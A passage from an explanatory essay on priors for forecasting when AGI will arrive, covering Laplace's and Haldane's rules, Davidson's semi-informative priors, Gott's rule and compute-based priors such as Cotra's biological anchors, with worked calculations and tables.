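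In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested giving a 50% prior probability to the hypothesis that every case goes the same way, and spreading the other 50% uniformly over p. After n cases without an exception, the probability of that hypothesis is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the chance that the next case is an exception is 1/(n + 2)². This prior works well for mathematical conjectures and laws of nature. Applied to 70 years without AGI, it gives a 98.6% probability that AGI will never arrive and a 0.17% chance that it will arrive within ten years.

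The result is so extreme because the only alternative to "never" is Laplace's uniform prior, which predicted AGI almost at once and was badly wrong. Davidson makes this point with a less extreme example, giving a 20% prior probability to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. By 2020, the probability of "impossible" had risen above 90%, leaving less than 2% for AGI by 2036.

The time unit then matters again, even after 70 years. With the same 20% in 1956 and yearly trials, the chance of AGI within ten years of 2026 is 0.7%. With monthly trials it is 0.06%, because the monthly version of the rule made early AGI more likely and so loses more credibility when AGI fails to appear. Sempere's point therefore holds only for a forecaster who is certain that Laplace's rule is the right model. In Davidson's example, cutting the chance of success in the first year from 50% to 1% raises the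 chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.6% to 6.3%, because a rule that makes early success unlikely loses much less credibility from the wait.

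## Semi-informative priors from reference classes

Davidson repairs Laplace's rule by basing the chance of success in the first year on the history of comparable projects, and otherwise keeps the method. He calls the result "semi-informative" because it uses general knowledge about research and technology but no evidence about AI systems.

His 8% chance of AGI by 2036 takes into account only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. It is therefore a forecast as of that date, but anyone can rerun the method from a later one.

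### Four inputs

A forecaster who uses the framework has to choose four things.

- A *trial* is a unit of effort that might produce AGI. In the simplest version it is one calendar year of sustained research. Davidson also tries trials that depend on the growth of research effort or computing power.
- The *start of the regime* is the date from which failures count. The lack of AGI before that date tells her little about the chances after it. He mostly uses 1956.
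- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it.
- The *number of virtual successes* sets how firmly she holds to that first estimate. With fewer virtual successes, each failure lowers her estimate by more.

Laplace's rule is the special case with yearly trials, a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success. The first-trial probability is the share of virtual trials that succeed. A forecaster who chooses a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success reasons as if she had seen one success and 299 failures before research began.

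### From the inputs to a forecast

Write the first-trial probability as 1/k and assume one virtual success, so that there are k − 1 virtual failures. After N real failures the record contains one success in k + N trials, and the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(k + N). The chance that the next n trials all fail is

(k+N−1)/(k+N) × (k+N)/(k+N+1) × … × (k+N+n−2)/(k+N+n−1) = (k+N−1)/(k+N+n−1),

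by the same cancellation as in Laplace's rule. Subtracting this from one gives

P(success in the next n trials) = n/(k + N + n − 1).

Davidson counted 64 years of failure and looked 16 years ahead, to 2036. With k = 300 the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%. With Laplace's k = 2 it gives 16/81, or 20%.

By 2026 there have been 70 years of failure, and ten years remain until 2036. With k = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is now 10/379, or 2.6%, compared with 12.3% under Laplace's rule. The 2.6% is down from 4.2%, almost entirely because less time remains before 2036. The chance over the next 16 years, to 2042, is 16/385, or still 4.2%.

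Under this formula, the chance of no success in the next n years is (N + k − 1)/(N + k − 1 + n), which is Gott's rule with k − 1 years added to the elapsed time. Choosing 1/300 is therefore equivalent to moving the start of AI research from 1956 back to 1657. The median remaining wait in 2026 is then 369 years, compared with 70 under Gott's rule.

Choosing the first-trial probability to match a forecast over a fixed period also makes the result independent of the time unit. Suppose a forecaster thinks in 1956 that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. With yearly trials, she needs a first-trial probability of 1/181, since 20/(181 + 19) is 10%. With monthly trials, she needs 1/2,161. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2026, her chance of AGI within the next ten years is 10/260 with yearly trials and 120/3,120 with monthly trials, both about 3.8%.

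### Choosing the first-trial probability

A reference class is a group of cases that resemble the one a forecaster cares about. Davidson uses four, and thinks the most informative is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He lists 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. If the first-trial probability is 1/k, half the probability falls within the first k − 1 years, so a median of 75 years would imply a first-trial probability of 1/76.

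But a list of successes leaves out the projects that failed. If two comparable projects failed for every one on the list, only a sixth of all the projects succeeded within 75 years. Solving 75/(k + 74) = 1/6 then gives a first-trial probability of 1/376. Davidson's conservative estimate, which tries to allow for this bias, is 1/300, or a 25% chance that AI research succeeds in its first century. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, or about a 50% chance in the first 50 years. He finds anything below 1/3,000 hard to defend, because it would imply only a 3% chance in a century, even though most experts consider AGI feasible and well-funded organisations are trying to build it.

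The second class is technology that has transformed work and society. Some people doubt AGI because its effects would be so large, and Davidson uses this class to quantify their doubt. He assumes two such transformations have happened so far, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI must be less likely than a transformation of any kind, so he gets an upper limit of 1/130 for the first-trial probability. He admits that perhaps no past development has had an impact comparable to AGI's, in which case the count of two is too high.

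Mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts, a research group, examined how long notable conjectures, not selected for difficulty, had stayed open. It found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson nonetheless considers this the least informative class, because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. One of the report's academic reviewers saw more value in it, as evidence of how often breakthroughs happen.

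Davidson uses the remaining class, transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, to check whether applying the same first-trial probability to every such project would predict an absurd number of successes. He supposes that there are ten of these projects and that fewer than half a success should be expected in ten years, which limits the first-trial probability to about 1/100. The formula gives roughly the same result if each project has already failed for 64 years, as AGI had. A first-trial probability of 1/100 then gives each project a 5.8% chance of success in the next decade, or 0.58 expected successes among the ten. A stricter limit of a quarter of a success lowers the maximum first-trial probability to 1/300.

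Davidson weighed these figures informally and settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. The table shows what different choices imply, assuming yearly trials from 1956.

| First-trial probability | AGI in the first 100 years | AGI by 2036, as seen in 2020 | AGI by 2036, as seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
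| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. The lower end of his range has the least support, since none of the classes produces an estimate as low as 1/1,000. In discussion after publication, he conceded that knowing AGI had not arrived by 2020 might have led him to set his range too low. If it did, the method counts the same failures twice, once in choosing the first-trial probability and again in the update.

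Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including hard business problems and very old ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Only the last of these ambitions has been achieved, and someone who thought AGI belonged with them would choose a probability well below 1/300. Davidson hoped that someone would test the method on developments that people in 1920 expected to be important later in the century. Such a test would be more useful than another reference class, because it could show whether events forecast this way happen about as often as the method predicts.

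### Why the other inputs matter less

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only to 1/370, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1/2 to 1/72. A forecaster who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from those 70 years, so it hardly matters exactly how she counts them.

Moving the start date from 1956 to 2012 more than triples the chance of AGI within ten years under Gott's rule, but raises it only from 2.6% to 3.1% with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

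Even a very early start date has a limited effect on the forecast if ancient years count for less than modern ones. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then counted equally, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen in 2020, would be 0.2%. Because technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, Davidson weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven millennia before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance by 2036 is about 3%.

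With v virtual successes and a first-trial probability of 1/k, the chance of success on the next trial after N failures is 1/(k + N/v). Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With one virtual success, the yearly chance falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600, which Davidson considers too large a drop, since 50 failures are not very surprising if the chance was 1 in 100 each year. With ten virtual successes, it falls only to 1/105 and takes another 50 failures to reach 1/110, which he considers too small a change. He prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 lowers the 2036 figure from 4.2% to 3.6%.

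He credits Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two philosophers who reviewed the report, with linking the number of virtual successes to the reference classes. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard to achieve, a forecaster could be confident in her first estimate and use many virtual successes. But the classes for AGI differ from one another and vary a lot internally, so she should use few.

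A very low forecast therefore has to come from a low first-trial probability. In this framework, 70 years of failed attempts give little support to the claim that AGI is unlikely soon, unless the person making it already thought AGI would take many centuries. The failures are mainly evidence against high first-trial probabilities, which made success by now likely.

### Mixing several rules

A forecaster who cannot settle on one first-trial probability can divide her belief among several, using a *hyperprior*, or prior over priors. Suppose she gives equal weight to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. The chance of 64 years without AGI is 12% under the first, 61% under the second and 94% under the third. By Bayes' rule, her weights in 2020 are 7%, 36% and 56%. Her chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if she had kept the weights equal.

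Davidson at first thought updating the weights was optional, but he changed his mind because fixed weights lead to contradictions. For example, a button might either make a sound on half of all presses or never make one, with a 50% chance of each. The chance of silence on the first three presses must then be more than 50%, since even a button that can make a sound may stay silent three times. But someone who never updates gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, so they give three silent presses a probability of 0.75³, or 42%.

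He treats the possibility that AGI can never be built as one more rule in the mixture. With a 20% initial weight on "impossible" and a first-trial probability of 1/300 for the rest, the weight on "impossible" rises to 23% by 2020, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. As with Laplace's rule, the shift is larger when the first-trial probability is higher. At 1/10, the weight on "impossible" rises to 67% and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 18% to 5.9%. He takes such large shifts as a reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

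His final estimates mix yearly trials, trials based on research effort or computing power, and the chance that AGI is impossible.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, yearly trials | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start of the regime | 1956 | mostly 1956 | mostly 2000 or later |
| Initial weight on yearly trials | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
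| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central 2036 figure is about twice what yearly trials alone give, because Davidson expected research effort and computing power to grow unusually fast until then. For 2100, yearly trials alone give 80/443, or 18%, close to his 20%. The difference is smaller because he assumed that the growth would slow after 2036 and because the mixture includes a chance that AGI never arrives.

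### The 8% in later use

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reads the same curve in its explainer *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) as giving a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044 and a median arrival date after 2100. It concludes that AGI this century is at least plausible, and that the failure to build it so far is weak evidence against its arrival by 2036. Epoch AI mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the chance of AGI by 2036 if the first-trial probability is 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would make that chance 15%.

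The 8% also needs updating for the years that have passed. Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. That is the figure from his report that applies in 2026, though it still relies on his forecasts of how research effort and computing power would grow.

He meant even the updated number to be combined with other evidence. In 2021 he thought the gap between existing systems and AGI should lower the forecast for the next few years, since AI could not run a company, write a novel or conduct scientific research. He thought surveys of AI researchers should raise it, as should a draft report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that transformative AI might need. Economic trends could push it either way, because income per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, while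 some models of the world economy over longer periods predict a sharp acceleration this century. He was comparing AGI with the AI of 2021, so a forecaster today has to make that comparison again instead of copying his adjustment.

One academic reviewer called the report the most serious attempt at the question they had seen, but would not bet money on its conclusions. They mainly objected that a single probability hides how unsure the forecaster is. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, yet people may reasonably act differently on the two. The reviewer wanted to keep a set of weighted distributions and choose the action that a person would regret least.

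In his reply, Davidson showed that this can change a decision. Suppose five equally weighted forecasts disagree, with four putting AGI far away and one putting it near. Preparing for AGI is worth 3 if it is near and nothing if it is far, while not preparing is worth 1 in either case. Preparing has an average value of 3/5, so someone who maximises average value does not prepare. But preparing falls short of the better choice by at most 1, and not preparing by at most 2, so someone who minimises the worst regret prepares. The reviewer's point is more about how to use the numbers than about the numbers themselves, and the reviewer thought the central estimate was as reasonable as any other if a single figure was required.

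### Early years with almost no chance

The same reviewer thought the report paid too little attention to how the chance of success changes over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, for instance, the forecast should change after each one. Yet the simple version of the framework gives every year from 1956 onwards the same unknown chance of success. Before updating on any failures, it makes the first year of research the most likely year for AGI to arrive, even though nobody could have built AGI in 1957, when the field had few researchers and very weak computers.

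Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic. He suggests that a forecaster who thinks AGI had no chance of arriving in the first ten years could start the count in 1966, though the chance would then jump suddenly when it should rise gradually. A better fix is to assume that AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own semi-informative prior.

Suppose it requires two independent achievements, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance that both are complete within n years of 1956 is (n/(n + 99))². This gives 25% after a century, the same as a single goal with a first-trial probability of 1/300. But the chance of AGI in the first year is now 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 300. The chance of arrival by 2026 is (70/169)², or 17.2%, and by 2036 it is (80/179)², or 20.0%. Given that AGI has not arrived by 2026, the chance by 2036 is therefore

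(20.0 − 17.2)/(100 − 17.2) = 3.4%.

The single-goal version gave 2.6%, so correcting the early years raises the forecast. As of 2020, Davidson's figure rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. He also simulated a version in which researchers must complete the achievements in order. Its yearly chance stays low for longer, but after about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the simple version's.

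The forecast rises because Davidson fixes the chance over the first century at 25%, so a lower chance in the early decades means a higher chance in the later ones. This is a fair way to compare the models, since the historical projects behind the 25% presumably had slow starts too. But a forecaster could instead fix the chance over 500 years. If she also thinks that AGI needs very many separate achievements, the period with almost no chance of AGI could extend well past 2036, and her forecast would fall. Davidson gives this view some weight but thinks the record of ambitious research makes it unreasonable to be confident in it.

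His calculation also assumes that she does not know how many achievements remain, so there may be only one. If she knew that three independent achievements remained, and applied Laplace's rule to each from 1956, her chance of AGI by 2036, as seen in 2020, would be 20% cubed, or 0.8%. Someone who believes she can identify the remaining achievements therefore has good reason to reject the 4%, but she is using evidence about AI, which the framework deliberately leaves out.

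Davidson's more general defence doesn't require anyone to believe in the trials. The four inputs produce a probability curve over the total time to AGI, and a forecaster can judge that curve directly. Depending on the number of virtual successes, the curve can have a constant hazard rate or follow a *Pareto distribution*, the power-law shape behind Gott's rule. He argues that any other reasonable curve with the same starting height and the same response to past failures would change the probability of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. For example, if the probability of arrival in each year stayed at 1/300 instead of declining, the chance by 2036, estimated from 2020, would be 5.3% instead of 4.2%.

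No curve in this family can rise over time or represent a date by which AGI will almost certainly have arrived. The family therefore cannot reproduce the log-uniform prior, whose upper bound is such a date. Davidson recommends the log-uniform prior for anyone who has a good reason to set an upper bound. He admits that he tested only a few alternatives and that his argument is not conclusive.

Still, a factor of two is small beside the tenfold range of his first-trial probabilities. The objection about early years is also weaker here than it was against Laplace's rule. If a forecaster with a first-trial probability of 1/300 ignored all 70 years of failure, her chance of AGI within ten years would rise only from 2.6% to 3.2%. Changes in the yearly chance of success matter more for the years ahead. Many more people work on AI now than in 1960, with far more computing power, but a framework that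 counts calendar years treats the next decade as no more productive than the first.

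## Measuring in compute or research effort instead of years

A forecaster could place her prior on the amount of research or computing power that AGI will take, rather than on calendar years, and then estimate when the total will reach that amount. Both quantities have grown exponentially, so the same type of prior can give very different dates depending on whether she applies it to years, research or computing power.

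### From amounts to dates

A prior proportional to 1/t keeps its form when t becomes t² or 1/t, but not when t becomes an exponential. Suppose the largest amount of computing power, or *compute*, that anyone has used to train one AI system is C today and will be Ce^(gt) in t years. If transformative AI needs an amount that is log-uniform between C and an upper limit B, the chance of reaching it within t years is

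P(T ≤ t) = ln(Ce^(gt)/C) / ln(B/C) = gt / ln(B/C).

If the compute used in the largest training run grows exponentially from C at a continuous rate of g per year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so a log-uniform prior over compute is a uniform prior over dates. The prior over dates ends after ln(B/C)/g years, when the largest training run reaches B, the upper bound of the prior over compute.

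Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. According to Epoch AI (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose the forecaster thinks that transformative AI needs at least as much compute as Grok 4 and at most ten billion times as much. That range spans ten factors of ten, and she gives each a 10% probability. If compute grows fivefold each year, a year covers 0.70 of a factor of ten, since log₁₀ 5 is 0.70, and so accounts for 7% of the original probability. Her median is 5/0.70, or 7.2 years, and compute reaches the top of the range after 14.3 years. With fourfold or sixfold annual growth, the median would be 8.3 or 6.4 years.

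Whether the growth lasts matters much more. Epoch AI expects it to continue through 2030, but also finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold each year. If the largest run cost $500 million today, the largest run at that rate would cost about $75 billion in four years, $4 trillion at the median date and more than a hundred times the world's yearly output by the end of the range. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, and thinks the growth of compute could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers respond by using more chips.

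The last column of the table assumes that growth falls to 1.5 times a year after year 4.

| Years from now | Arrival by then, constant growth | Arrival by then, slower growth after year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 4 | 28% | 28% |
| 7 | 49% | 33% |
| 10 | 70% | 39% |
| 14 | 98% | 46% |
| 20 | 100% | 56% |

After the slowdown, each year accounts for only 1.8% of the original probability. Compute grows by 2.8 factors of ten in the first four years, and the other 2.2 needed to reach the median take 12.5 years. The median therefore moves from 7.2 years to 16.5, even though her view of how much compute transformative AI needs has not changed.

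A prior over years, combined with a forecast of compute growth, also implies a prior over the compute needed for transformative AI. If a forecaster has a log-uniform prior over 1 to 1,000 years, she gives a one-third chance to a wait of 100 to 1,000 years. If she also expects compute to keep growing 5 times a year, she gives the same chance to transformative AI needing between 10^70 and 10^699 times the compute of today's largest training run. Nobody has a reason to give such large requirements that much probability, so someone who takes waits of several centuries seriously must expect the growth to stop or think that something other than compute is missing.

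Restarting a prior over compute causes the opposite error from restarting one over years. Davidson estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the forecaster had started her ten factors of ten there, Grok 4 would have used up 3.2 of them, and she would now give a 10% chance of arrival in the coming year, with a median of under five years. Restarting from Grok 4 lowers that chance to 7% and lengthens the median to 7.2 years. Under this prior the hazard rate rises over time, because a uniform prior over dates assumes arrival by its end-point.

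### Gott's rule with a growing input

The reasoning behind Gott's rule works for any quantity that accumulates, not only for years. Suppose researchers have put R researcher-years into AI so far, and this total is equally likely to be any share of what AGI needs. The chance that AGI needs at least Z researcher-years is then R/Z. If the total grows at a rate g, it will be Re^(gr) in r years, so

P(no AGI within r years) = R / (Re^(gr)) = e^(−gr).

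This is a constant hazard rate of g. If g is 10%, the chance of AGI within ten years is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, compared with 12.5% when the forecaster counts years. The median is always 6.9 years away, so each year without AGI makes the median date one year later, compared with two years later when the forecaster counts years.

Gott's rule gives a 90% chance that a process ends before its total so far has grown tenfold, whatever unit we use to measure the total. If the unit is years since 1956, tenfold growth takes another 630 years. It takes 23 years if the unit is research that grows 10% a year, and 17 months if it is compute that grows fivefold a year. Applied to the compute used in the largest training run, the rule gives an 80% chance of AGI within a year.

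In 2020, that version would have given only a 0.06% chance (3 × 10^23 / 5 × 10^26) that training runs would reach the size of Grok 4 without producing AGI, which most researchers would say is what happened. Applied to years instead, the rule would have given a 91% chance in 2020 of no AGI by 2026. The version that counts research does badly over longer periods. In 1976, with 10% growth, it would have given a 0.7% chance of fifty years without AGI.

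These failures count against combining Gott's rule with a fast-growing input, not against measuring in compute itself. The log-uniform prior that starts at GPT-3 gave a 68% chance of no AGI by the time of Grok 4, because it spreads probability across many factors of ten, whereas Gott's rule puts nearly all of it in the first factor of ten.

### Are most observers near the end?

Another argument for early dates is based on the number of people involved instead of researcher-years. In a field that grows exponentially until it reaches its goal, about half of all the people who ever take part arrive during the last doubling. Someone who works on AI, or who wonders when AGI will come, should therefore expect to be near the end. If the cumulative number of such people doubles every five years, the argument implies a 50% chance of AGI within five years and 75% within ten.

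The claim about the group is correct if growth continues until AGI. People who used the argument in 1976 would have been wrong, but they were few, and most people who ever use it could still be right. As with Caves's dogs, this does not determine the probability of being right for one forecaster in 2026, who knows how many people came before her.

Caves's objection to Gott's rule applies here too. A history with more participants is also more likely to include any given person. Once the millionth participant allows for this, she learns from her position only that a million people were not enough to produce transformative AI.

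A forecaster who measures research effort also has to decide whom to count. The number of AI researchers has grown much more slowly than the number of people who ask about AI timelines. If the number asking doubles every year, the argument gives a 50% chance of AGI within a year. The same arithmetic applies to any goal that attracts a fast-growing number of people, even one they later abandon. Growth doesn't guarantee success, and AI itself has gone through "winters", when funding and interest fell.

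### Davidson's researcher-year trials

Davidson's framework can also count inputs instead of years. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He derives this unit from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology, L the number of researchers and R the total researcher-years. The model sets

dA/dt = δLA^φ,

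where δ is a constant and φ describes how earlier progress affects later research. If φ is positive, progress makes further research more productive, and if it is negative, new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A^φ and integrating over time gives

A^(1−φ) / (1 − φ) = δR,

so A is proportional to R^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ). This requires φ to be below 1. Davidson's evidence for that is that the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. With φ at 1 or more, progress would have sped up.

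He then assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Since a 1% rise in R always raises A by the same percentage (2.01% if φ is one half), all 1% rises in R are equally likely to produce AGI too. If research grows at a steady rate, each year contains the same number of trials.

To set the first-trial probability, Davidson supposes that his central figure of 1/300 a year suits a field that grows 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. He puts the growth of AI research at 11%, based mainly on the number of published papers. One year of AI research then contains about 2.5 years' worth of typical research, since ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 is 2.5. The 64 years to 2020 become 160 trials of typical length, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. The formula from the calendar-year version gives

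40 / (300 + 160 + 40 − 1) = 8.0%,

about double the 4.2% from calendar years. Rerunning it from 2026 gives 25/499, or 5.0%, for AGI by 2036, compared with 2.6%.

Estimates of how fast AI research has grown range from 3% to 21% a year, which puts the probability of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, between 3.2% and 11%. If typical fields grow at 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, the central estimate falls to 5.1%. Faster growth has a limited effect because it adds past failures as well as future attempts. If the field's growth rate has been constant since 1956, the probability cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, however high that rate is.

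Davidson rejects the simpler option of treating each researcher-year as one trial. In an exponentially growing field, this concentrates the probability around one period, such as 50 years after the start. Like any constant hazard rate, it also leaves the forecaster equally confident about the coming year after a thousand years of failure or a million. Davidson avoids this by counting percentage increases in researcher-years, so that a doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 is as informative as one from a million to two million.

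### Davidson's compute trials

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run so far. Davidson started from the compute one dollar would buy in 1956. The price of compute fell by 11 orders of magnitude between then and 2020, when GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. He expected the price to fall by two more orders of magnitude by 2036 and considered two levels of spending for the largest run, $100 million and $100 billion.

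He also needs to convert between research and compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, which is equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute. The research total roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

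As a check, he tries biological comparisons that do not depend on this exchange rate. His colleague Joe Carlsmith estimates that matching the human brain takes about 10^15 FLOP per second. Running such a system for two weeks, long enough to find its bugs, uses 10^21 FLOP. Running it for thirty years, the time a human takes to grow up and learn, uses 10^24 FLOP. Another colleague, Ajeya Cotra, estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed 10^41 FLOP.

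| How Davidson sets the prior | AGI by 2036, $100 million run | AGI by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| From research trials, at five doublings to one | 7% | 13% |
| 50% chance by 10^24 FLOP, counting from 1956 | 9% | 16% |
| 50% chance by 10^41 FLOP, counting from 10^21 | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP | 15% | 29% |

The third row gives higher chances than the second, although under its prior AGI will probably need far more compute. GPT-3 already used close to 10^24 FLOP, so the second prior had given AGI nearly a 50% chance of arriving by 2020 and lost credibility when it didn't. The third prior had given AGI little chance of arriving by then, so it lost much less. Davidson weights the four rows and the two levels of spending equally, which gives 15%.

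In the log-uniform row, Davidson sets aside 20% for the chance that AGI needs more compute than evolution used. He spreads the other 80% evenly over the 20 factors of ten between 10^21 and 10^41, which gives each factor a 4% probability. By his count, training runs had ruled out 2.7 of these factors by 2020, leaving 89% of the probability. The lower-spending forecast adds another 3.3 factors by 2036, so the probability of AGI by then is 3.3 × 4% / 89%, or 15%.

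Davidson uses a log-uniform prior here because his usual trial-based prior concentrates probability near the lower limit when there is also an upper limit. If someone rules out AGI below 10^20 FLOP and is 90% sure that it needs less than 10^40, a semi-informative prior puts more than half the probability below 10^23. If they are 95% sure, it puts more than half below 10^21.

Compute has grown much faster than Davidson's lower forecast, in which a $100 million training run at the prices he forecast for 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training Grok 4 already took nearly that much. His higher forecast is a thousand times greater, and the largest run would reach it around 2031 if compute grew fivefold a year. As of 2026, training runs have ruled out 5.7 of the 20 factors of ten, leaving 77% of the probability. Ten more years of fivefold annual growth would cover another 7 factors of ten,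 which gives a 36% chance of AGI by 2036. If growth slows to 1.5 times a year after 2030, the chance is 20%.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Davidson took the evolution figure from a draft of Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which made this approach well known. The report forecast when it would become feasible to train transformative AI. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra found that available compute had grown steadily for years and that better algorithms had made each FLOP go further at a fairly steady pace. She combined the two trends into "effective" compute. She then estimated the compute required by taking a weighted average of several guesses based on biology.

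The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then the share of this distribution that lies below the effective compute available in that year. The guesses were many factors of ten apart, but effective compute growing at a steady exponential rate would cross that range in decades. For example, if it grew tenfold every three years, it would go from 10^24 to 10^41 in 51 years. Her median was around 2052, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*.

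Cotra later moved her forecast earlier, which she attributed more to further thought and conversations with other people than to events. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credits her report with anticipating the current AI boom, but concludes that a timeline centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", since most discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute required was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The same post reports that Daniel Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced the biological estimates with his own.

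This criticism affects any prior over compute. A forecaster can measure how fast compute is growing, but she has no comparable data on how much AGI needs. Even the compute needed to rerun evolution is a doubtful upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that rerunning evolution would include simulating the environments in which animals lived, and the cost of that might not fall as fast as the cost of training neural networks. One contributor thought that shortcuts could make the simulation a million times cheaper, which is six orders of magnitude. If a log-uniform prior covers 20 orders of magnitude, each has a 5% probability. Raising the upper end by six orders of magnitude reduces that to 3.8%, while lowering it by six increases it to 7.1%.

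### Choosing what to count

The table compares forecasts for the ten years from 2026, assuming that growth continues at current rates.

| Prior | What it counts | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | Years since 1956 | 12.5% |
| Gott's rule | Total research, growing 10% a year | 63% |
| Davidson, first-trial probability 1/300 | Years since 1956 | 2.6% |
| Davidson, first-trial probability 1/300 | Total research, growing 11% a year | 5.0% |
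| Davidson, first-trial probability 1/300 | Largest training run, at five doublings to one | 13% |
| Log-uniform | 1 to 1,000 years from now | 33% |
| Log-uniform | 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP, with 20% beyond | 36% |
| Log-uniform | Ten factors of ten above Grok 4 | 70% |

Research effort and compute are more plausible causes of success than the passing of years. If everyone stopped working on AI, time would pass without bringing AGI any closer. But Davidson admits that counting trials in researcher-years leaves out the benefit of spreading research over time, which matters if some results depend on earlier ones. His compute trials are narrower still, because they count only increases in the size of the largest training run. If developers stopped setting records, the trials would stop too, and the model's probability of AGI would fall to zero even if researchers kept having good ideas.

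Counting algorithmic progress avoids that result. If algorithms keep improving as they did on ImageNet, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or 1.7 a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 8.6 a year instead of 5, and the median in the earlier illustration falls from 7.2 years to 5.4. One image benchmark is weak evidence for that rate, and some of the improvement may itself depend on having more compute for experiments. Davidson suggests that future work could define a trial as a 1% rise in a combined measure of research and compute.

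A forecaster who counts inputs must also say what happens when input growth stops. If yearly research stays at today's level, the total grows linearly. For research that had been growing at 10% a year, Gott's rule then gives the same forecasts as it would with 10 years elapsed, and the chance of AGI within ten years is 50%, down from 63% if growth continues. Levelling off affects Davidson's forecasts much more in the long run. If research grows 4.3% a year until 2100 and then levels off, his central prior gives a 51% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years from 1956, compared with 3% when he counts calendar years. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, similarly notes that slower growth of compute and labour in later years stretches its own model's distribution towards late dates.

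As long as growth continues, even greatly underestimating the amount required delays the predicted date only slightly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding until the speed-up reaches 20 times, the level its forecasters associate with an automated coder. They estimate that the speed-up over working without AI doubles every 3.6 months, though Kokotajlo's own median is 5 months. If the threshold were 200 times instead, the date would be only 12 to 17 months later. This assumes a constant doubling time, so the forecaster's main uncertainty should be about the trend.

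Inputs also depend on results. Davidson notes that investors would spend $100 billion on a training run only if earlier systems had shown promise, and that rapid growth in the number of researchers is a sign of progress. He does not model this dependence in his trials. If a forecaster raises her prior because spending has grown, and then updates on the progress that attracted the money, she partly counts the same evidence twice.

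Choosing compute raises a similar problem. Many people now regard it as the main driver of AI because large training runs have worked so well. The person who went into isolation in 1956 would not know about these results. Davidson says his biological comparisons also depart somewhat from the spirit of his project. Choosing compute because of these results is legitimate, but the resulting prior already includes some evidence about AI.

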